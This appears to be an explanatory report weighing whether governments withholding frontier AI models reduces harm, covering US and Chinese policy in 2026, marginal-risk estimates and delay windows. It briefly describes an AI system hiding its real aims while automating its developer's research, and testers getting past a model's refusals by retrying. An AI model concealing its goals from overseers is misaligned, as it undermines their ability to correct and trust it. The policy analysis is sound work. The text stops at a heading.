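# Does Withholding Frontier AI Models Under State Control Reduce Harm?

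## What would state-controlled withholding mean, and which harms could it change?

State-controlled withholding is a proposal for a government, rather than private companies, to run the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and keep the public from using them. The aim is to make dangerous capabilities harder for criminals, terrorists and rival powers to reach. The main worries are what a government might do with a capability that nobody else has, accidents in systems that few outsiders can examine, and the loss of the useful work they could have done. Private companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, currently build the leading systems, and no publicly known government project is at their level.

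### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. General capability means that one model can handle many kinds of tasks, such as translation, programming, and chemistry questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organizations can afford to build one.

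Developers train such a model by feeding enormous quantities of text, images and other data to a network of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections. These strengths are numbers called weights, and by the end of training they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how openly developers should share advanced models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Copying the finished weights takes far less effort, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

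Release means letting people outside the developer and its government use a model. A developer can offer the model as a paid service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The weights then stay on machines the company controls, and the company can monitor requests, refuse some and close accounts. A developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". It cannot recall them afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored. Trusted access is narrower than either option because only vetted users can use the model, usually under monitoring. Anthropic chose it in 2026 for Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills.

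Withholding a model means not releasing it, though the holder may still use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, to write code and do the research that leads to the next model. The internal copy may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public version would. In a state project, the internal users could be a very large group that includes ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as the engineers.

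### Two separate changes

The proposal would change both who builds the model and whether outsiders can use it, though either change can happen without the other. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that in 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The government had neither built the model nor owned it. Companies also withhold models voluntarily. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than those they sell.

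A government can also pay for a model and then share it. South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of equity into a frontier project starting in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open-source models, which suggests but doesn't guarantee that the model will be released. The closest thing to an example of a state both building and withholding a model is a scenario in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). It describes how the US government might run a single project under its direct control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should do this.

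| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Company builds** | The OpenAI models behind ChatGPT | Unreleased models in internal use at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **State builds or directs** | South Korea's planned frontier project, if it releases its model | A centralised US government project (a scenario only) |

There is no known case today of a state building a frontier model and withholding it. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government 30 days of access before release. The Cairo Review describes the government's role under this arrangement as that of an evaluator and early user, "not as owner or operator". A secret project elsewhere would be hard to detect.

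The rows are less distinct than they look in the table. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, lists three possible forms of national project: nationalising the existing developers, setting up an independent government project, or forming a public-private partnership. In soft nationalisation, a government instead controls private companies through orders, contracts, licences or shares without owning them outright. A model belongs in the state row if officials decide who may use the finished model, regardless of which organisation developed it.

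Keeping the two changes apart matters because people often treat an argument for one as an argument for both. Evidence that releasing a model is dangerous supports withholding it, which a company can do itself. If companies guard their weights badly, that is a reason for government help with security, but a well-guarded model can still be on sale.

### Five routes to harm, and a cost

A frontier model can lead to serious harm through misuse by outsiders, theft or leak, loss of control, abuse by those who hold it, and conflict between states. The benefits people lose when they cannot use the model also count as a harm. Withholding can reduce some of these six harms while increasing others.

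Withholding most directly affects misuse by outsiders. A criminal who cannot send requests to a model cannot use it to break into a bank or plan a biological attack, so this harm should fall. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. For computer attacks, there is good reason to think the marginal risk is above zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI, and it cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The benefit of withholding lasts only for the delay window, the time until outsiders can use an equally capable model from somewhere else. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months, which would make the window short.

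Withholding a model does little to prevent its weights from being stolen or leaked. A company that sells a model as a service already keeps the weights to itself, and the same file can still be stolen if the company stops selling. Withholding does prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can spread capabilities even when the teacher's weights haven't leaked. State ownership might protect the weights better than non-release alone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance. However, a model that only one government has is presumably a more attractive target.

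Researchers use "loss of control" to mean an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Withholding removes the copies that outside customers would have run, but training and internal use continue, and much of the danger may lie there. Stix and colleagues describe a system that hides its real aims while it automates the developer's own research, and they note that many of their concerns would remain the same if companies merged with government projects. The evidence is no longer purely hypothetical, since Mills attributes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. Mills also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but its evidence stops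 before December 2025, and it defines the term more strictly, as having no clear path to regaining control. Withholding probably does little to reduce this risk. It could increase the risk if the holder relaxes its safeguards, or reduce it if a government without competitors chooses to go slowly.

Of the routes to harm, withholding is most likely to worsen abuse by those who hold the model. It gives one small group exclusive access to a capability that others cannot match. Officials could use the model to surveil opponents or keep themselves in office. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing and oversight, warned that narrow political interests or corrupt and authoritarian regimes could abuse even the power to restrict private models. Owning the models outright is a larger power. The paper also gives the main reply, that governments, unlike companies, answer to the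 public. The strength of this reply depends on the government in question.

Informed people disagree about whether state control would raise or lower the risk of conflict between states. Governments that control their own developers could in principle make and keep an agreement to slow down, but they could also frighten each other. The Cairo Review argues that Washington and Beijing each tend to read the other's growing control over its AI companies as a sign of militarisation, and respond by tightening control over their own. Both claims are arguments about how governments would behave, and no state project exists to test them on.

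Withholding a model also means giving up its benefits. One is defence, because the skills attackers use to find software flaws also help engineers find and repair them. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Withholding keeps such tools from most of the people who would use them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists further benefits of open models, in competition, open science and the spread of technology, and judges that these likely outweigh the marginal risks at the frontier. That judgement dates from April 2025, when frontier models were weaker than they are today.

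Withholding a model need not forfeit all its benefits, since the holder can keep the model and share its results. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A government could likewise distribute software repairs or medical findings, but it would then choose whose problems got attention.

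### Compared with what?

Whether these effects reduce harm overall depends on what would happen otherwise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate, national and allied projects and prefers a US-led allied partnership. It says the partnership's costs, benefits and risks "cannot be assessed in isolation".

Under unregulated release, companies sell or publish what they like. Under regulated private release, they still build and sell models, but the law sets conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version on 30 November 2026 that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators placed inside the companies, and government authority to block training or releases (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, republished from Axios). Congress had passed no such law by then, so this comparison is partly hypothetical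 in the United States. Under private withholding, companies keep their best models for internal use, which Anthropic and OpenAI staff were debating in November 2026, according to Mills.

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 70 successful computer break-ins a year, and a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software.

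- If a company sells the model to anyone, attackers gain more from it than hospitals do, and break-ins rise to 100.
- If the law makes the company screen its customers and give hospitals a head start on repairs, break-ins fall to 50.
- If a government builds the model and keeps it for other purposes, neither attackers nor hospitals have it, and the number stays at 70.

State withholding then leaves 70 break-ins a year, 30 fewer than unregulated release and 20 more than regulated release. Private withholding also leaves 70, so moving control from a private owner to the state doesn't reduce break-ins. The case for state control has to rest on something else, such as better protection of the weights.

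The ranking could easily change. If screening works badly and regulated release leads to 90 break-ins, state withholding leads to 20 fewer. If the government uses its model to find flaws and sends the repairs to hospitals, withholding might lead to fewer than 50. The figure of 70 holds only during the delay window, because once attackers can get an equal model elsewhere, hospitals without one are worse off than before. The example also leaves out abuse, accidents and war, any of which could do more harm than the break-ins.

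### What kind of evidence exists

Nobody has observed a government building a frontier model and withholding it, so all the evidence is indirect. The closest cases are the frontier models that companies or US officials restricted in 2026. These cases are few and recent, companies built all the models, and some of what outsiders know comes from anonymous employees or the companies themselves. Formal models of racing and secrecy can show what follows from given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Older secret state programmes, such as the Manhattan Project, show how governments guarded a dangerous technology, but the comparison is limited because a thief can copy model weights, whereas an atomic bomb requires scarce physical material.

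The evidence is also stronger for some harms than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while much of the evidence on other risks comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

A simple count of known incidents would make withholding look safer than it is. Victims, users and outside researchers can report misuse of a released model, but the public may learn of an incident inside the organisation that holds a withheld model only if that organisation discloses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties to disclose mostly begin when a developer releases a system to outsiders.

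## Who has proposed state control, and how far have governments gone?

The best-known plan for a state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he predicted that the US government would take charge of frontier development by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he called "The Project". A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site to continue their work. Aschenbrenner thought the government might work with AI companies much as the Defense Department works with private contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it would not have to buy the companies.

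He was more worried about China than about criminals. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by about the end of the decade, and thought it would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. He argued that private companies could not keep their weights and methods from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something so powerful. The strongest models would stay inside the project, at least at first, though he also wanted the US to share peaceful uses with other countries. Of the main proposals, his comes closest to having a state both direct frontier development and withhold the resulting models.

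In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give their supplies the highest priority. This meant state funding and direction, but not necessarily withholding. The commission did not specify who could use the finished model, so a company could build AGI with public money and then sell it. The main aim was to build AGI before China did, and a government in a hurry may give safety work less time.

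### Public ownership without withholding

The calls for public ownership in 2026 start from a different worry, that a few companies and their investors control AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a takeover only if the two companies fail financially. They consider failure quite possible because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give similar ones away. The government would then split each company into a research side, which would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and a computing side, which would run like a public water or electricity utility.

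Schneier and Sanders want AI to be a public good, with models that are open and transparent rather than withheld. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Their plan would change who builds the models but keep them available, so it would do little to stop misuse by outsiders. It might still reduce other harms, because they expect that scientists would cooperate instead of duplicating training runs, and that the government could limit the resources spent on training according to the public benefit.

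The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further on ownership in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, arguing that the US should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls the technology a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, expects it to destroy white-collar jobs, and treats the matter as one of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The plan would face a legal obstacle, since the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

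Ackerman's reasons for confiscating the models don't settle whether the public should have access to them. Someone who believes AI is a weapon might want to restrict it, though worry about oligarchs could be a reason to share it. He also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation would give their technology to that same state unless other institutions controlled it.

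### The case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both outright state ownership of AI companies and softer forms such as government shareholdings. He argues that under government ownership, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, choices now left to competition. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts a bureaucracy would have picked them. He also thinks the US would lose ground to other countries by giving up the private investment and experimentation that put it ahead.

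Thierer also argues that state control encourages favouritism, because companies that depend on officials put their effort into pleasing them, and the officials come to protect the companies. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated US airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's recent use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that officials with similar influence over AI companies would shape the information the public gets from their models.

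Thierer's examples mostly involve industries that serve the public, such as airlines and broadcasting. They are good evidence that political control can protect incumbents and leave customers with fewer choices, but weaker evidence about a project that sells nothing. His argument about speech also applies less directly to such a project, because officials can't bias the answers people get from a model they can't use. His warning about favouritism applies more directly, because a state project would still award enormous contracts and secrecy would make favours harder to notice. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, which would leave private companies in charge of their models.

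### From visibility to ownership

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is very broad, since a government can subsidise a company's electricity without having any say over who uses the company's models.

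The Cairo Review gives a more useful account of how soft nationalisation could escalate in the United States. It describes three stages, with outright ownership as a last resort beyond them:

- **Visibility** means that the government knows what companies are building. Companies report test results, incidents and large computing clusters, but still decide what to release.
- **Conditional permission** gives the government a say over some training runs and releases. It can limit use to vetted customers or restrict the publication of weights.
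- **Operational integration** ties development to the state through classified work, secure facilities, defence contracts and government direction of computing capacity.
- **Ownership** means taking over the company itself, probably after a crisis or because the other measures have failed.

A government can therefore withhold a model at the stage of conditional permission, long before taking ownership. Ownership would also give it control over the rest of the company's work, including how the company uses models internally, whom it hires and what it trains next.

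The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the US government towards operational integration or beyond. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, regulators might learn of a major advance too late, the armed forces might come to depend on frontier models, or a rival such as China might make a breakthrough. Only the first two are mainly about safety, so state control could grow for military reasons even if it did nothing to reduce misuse.

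Practical obstacles make a sudden takeover unlikely. The Cairo Review lists questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and notes that the laboratories are tied up in cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals. The US government could probably overcome many of these obstacles if it were frightened enough, so they are a better guide to the next year or two than to what would happen after a catastrophe.

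### The United States: early access without a veto

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up the voluntary arrangement for early government access. Agencies first design classified tests of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

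The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release, which may come well before a public one. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises requiring a licence or permission before release. This order therefore gives officials no power to stop a developer if they dislike what they find.

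Other parts of the order spread capabilities instead of restricting them. They direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. They also create a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. A state project could use a similar clearinghouse to distribute repairs produced by a withheld model.

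Industry had weakened the order before Trump signed it. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, but some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May, hours before it was due to start, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to argue that a 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the version he signed (Fortune, 2026).

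It is less clear how voluntary the review is in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order builds significant institutions for examining models before release. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation before major launches. A company that wants government contracts, or help getting chips and electricity, has good reason to go along. Officials have also shown that they can use powers well beyond voluntary review, as they did when they temporarily restricted Fable 5 in June.

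Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a second directive, which aimed to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. That same day he told reporters his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Buntz also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Kalash.

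These shareholding proposals are mainly about who gets the profits. Kalash recommends that an independent public fund hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may become reluctant to investigate the company. A passive 5% stake would give officials no power to withhold a model, but Sanders's 50% might give them a great deal, depending on its voting rights. State shareholding could even increase harm if a government with money at stake was lenient on safety rules.

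In Congress, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy plan.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Since June the administration has mostly asked companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, lists four commitments: internal controls to monitor what models can do, internal teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order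 and industry accord* (2026), the vice president presented it as evidence that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, the companies choose their own auditors, and the committees belong to the companies' own boards. This arrangement may catch some accidents early, but it gives the government no control over releases.

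On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The name follows an order he signed five days earlier, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes its main job as examining the risks and opportunities of AI and recommending what role the federal government should play. The task force will also look at how companies report breaches and other incidents, and what the government can do with its existing powers.

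The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that runs until about 12 February 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. They also warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and one of the leaders is building a system for those reports. According to a White House account, however, they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

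In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. The National Law Review explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that misuse the technology. Such prosecution punishes misuse after a model is released and leaves the model available to everyone else.

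In the latest step, officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce a process for checking that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and board committees will aim to meet and review compliance. None of these steps lets officials block a release, but the law that Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November would, and it would move the US firmly into conditional permission.

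### China: steering private laboratories

The Chinese government has far more power over its companies than the US government does, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "steering before seizure". Officials can require companies to file and register their models, review their security, direct state purchases, allocate computing capacity and pair companies with state-owned enterprises. They can also give instructions through Communist Party channels. A private laboratory under this much influence can serve national goals while keeping its owners and name.

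Seizing a laboratory could damage what makes it valuable. Chinese frontier companies depend on open research networks, commercial customers, the freedom to try new designs and young engineers who can move elsewhere. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers or be slowed by bureaucracy, and privileged access to state computers might not make up for that. Chinese policy documents stress pay reform, mobility and support for private firms, which suggests that officials see the problem. If a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if there were a war or serious accident, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten licensing and demand access before taking formal ownership.

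Chinese authorities nevertheless discussed limiting overseas access to the country's strongest models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source development, which some observers read as a decision to favour open weights. Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi had called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

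The first detailed rules came on 16 October, when two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a licence. The additions are a draft, but companies had to start registering the affected exports immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system and thinks the government wants better information before it decides what to license. Registration belongs to the visibility stage, and licensing would belong to the conditional permission stage.

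According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft's thresholds for large models include 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters, and a top-ten world ranking on relevant leaderboards. The proposal is narrower than withholding because it restricts only the transfer of technology, including weights. Foreigners could still use the same models through websites, apps and paid connections.

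Registration has not led to refusal so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports, citing an account linked to Chinese state television, that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. This suggests that officials treat publishing weights as a kind of export, even though anyone inside China could download them too.

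The public consultation ended on 15 November, and the proposal was still a draft when Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson described companies' behaviour that month in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, and Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The timing fits the government's signals, but Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since it is easier to make money from a model that customers can't run themselves.

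### Where the two countries stand

The stages overlap, and a government can be further along in some respects than in others. The United States is mainly at the visibility stage, with occasional steps into conditional permission. China already uses a form of conditional permission at home and is extending it to exports.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Voluntary tests and early access | Compulsory filing, plus interim registration of AI exports |
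| Conditional permission | Ad hoc, as with Fable 5 | Regulatory control at home; export licences in draft |
| Operational integration | Growing in defence and intelligence | Growing through computing, state purchases and state-owned firms |
| Ownership | Talk of shareholdings | Steering preferred to seizure |

The US may be ahead of China in integrating AI laboratories into military and intelligence work. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA, and reports suggest that the agency has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review reports no known evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are as deeply involved with their own armed forces. Such work would be secret in China, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that it isn't happening.

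## How much misuse by outsiders does withholding prevent?

Withholding a model prevents only the harm it would add to what people could do without it, and only while the delay lasts. That is usually much less than all the harm people could do with the model. The evidence on how much harm withholding prevents comes from tests of companies' models, one large laboratory experiment and a formal model of cyberattack and defence.

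### Marginal risk

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a broad consensus that the risks of open models should be judged by marginal risk. This is how much releasing a model could raise or lower a risk compared with closed models and other existing technologies.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a method for this comparison, which requires choosing a baseline, checking existing defences, and considering how easily people could build new ones. Email filters, for instance, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes convincing fraud may add less harm than expected. Defences are weaker against sexual images of real people made without their consent, which users can produce by adapting open models.

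The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. If a new model can answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but a free model can already answer 78%, the new model's score is weak evidence of added risk.

### A simple estimate

Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate of the harm that withholding averts:

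- **h** is the harm outsiders would do with the model each month if its developer released it.
- **p** is the share of that harm they could do with models already available.
- **L** is the delay window in months.
- **q** is the monthly rate at which the withheld model leaks or thieves steal it.

Without leaks, withholding prevents h(1 − p) units of harm a month for L months. With leaks, the chance that the model is still secret after t months is e^(−qt), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the monthly benefit by this chance and adding up over the whole window gives:

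harm averted = h(1 − p)(1 − e^(−qL)) / q

Suppose that h is 10 units, p is 0.4 and q is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of a leak each month. Withholding then prevents 6 units a month until there is a leak. Over four months it prevents about 22 units, compared with 24 if leaks were impossible. Over seven months it prevents about 35, compared with 42.

The values of h, p and q are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a frontier model. Changing one at a time shows which of them matter most:

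| Assumptions | Averted if L = 4 | Averted if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 10, p = 0.4, q = 0.05 | 22 | 35 |
| Twice the harm (h = 20) | 44 | 71 |
| Existing models nearly as useful (p = 0.8) | 7 | 12 |
| Existing models of little use (p = 0.1) | 33 | 53 |
| Four times the leak rate (q = 0.2) | 17 | 23 |

Doubling h doubles the benefit. The value of p matters just as much, because a model that is only slightly better than its predecessors is hardly worth withholding, however dangerous it looks on its own. Leaks matter less over a few months, but they limit the benefit of a long window. At the starting values, the total benefit can never exceed h(1 − p)/q, or 120 units, even if no equal model ever appears elsewhere.

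Withholding the model prevents a small share of the harm outsiders could do with it. At 10 units of harm a month, they would do 240 units over two years, and withholding the model for four months would prevent about 9% of that. The rest would still happen, first with older models and later with an equally capable one.

The formula overstates the benefit of withholding in one respect, because it keeps p fixed until the window closes, whereas in practice other models improve gradually. If p rose steadily from 0.4 to 1 over four months, withholding would avert only about 12 units even with no leaks. The formula may also understate the benefit, because it assumes that every criminal gets the model as soon as it leaks, and a thief might well keep it secret.

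For rare disasters, h has to be an average over possible outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of an event that does 10,000 units of harm also comes to 10 units a month, but there would be no steady stream of incidents from which to estimate h.

### How long is the delay window?

The best general estimate, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, is that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combines scores from many tests into a single index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

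The method counts an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores could plausibly be statistical noise. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch also gives two reasons why the four-month estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The second reason matters more here, because a state project would withhold the kind of model that Epoch's index leaves out.

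Such lags can also be measured only after an open model has caught up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index to calculate that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that time was stronger, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to match it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper figure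 comes from simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. However, most of the progress it measured came before April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 now the leading open model. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for L, and the lag in hacking is probably nearer the top of it.

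The open model that eventually matches a withheld one may also be harder to control than the withheld one would have been. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by trying again a few times. A long attack run also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

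### Who withholds matters

Those figures assume that outsiders have to wait for an open-weight model. If only one company withholds a model, outsiders only have to wait for its nearest competitor, which may sell something similar within weeks. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. For attackers who needed only that level of skill, the delay was about two weeks, which averts about 3 units at the starting values.

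Mythos was still well ahead at some tasks, so one company withholding its model can delay some kinds of misuse longer than others. The length of the delay also depends on whether competitors' models have safeguards, since a similar model that refuses most criminal requests doesn't fully replace an unrestricted one.

A state that withholds all its domestic models can remove those competitors too. If the United States did so alone, L would depend mainly on Chinese developers, and the range of four to seven months would be a sensible first estimate. Those developers or their government could lengthen it. In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). China's draft export rules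 could cause a much longer delay if officials began refusing permission to publish weights.

The result would be different if only China withheld its models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found China's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. It also ranked GLM-5.2 below some American models that anyone could buy, such as Opus 4.8. Outsiders could switch to those at once, so L would be close to zero in terms of capability. Withholding would still deprive criminals of models they can run without monitoring.

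If all the leading states withheld their models, outsiders would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to build comparable ones, or for hardware and training methods to become cheap enough for a smaller group to do so. No one has measured how long this would take. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, but the developers of those models could learn from released frontier models. Without them, catching up might take much longer.

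Leaks matter most in this last case. With a two-year window and the starting values, withholding prevents about 84 units, compared with 144 if the model never leaks. An international agreement to withhold would therefore be worth much less if any participant had poor security.

### Distillation

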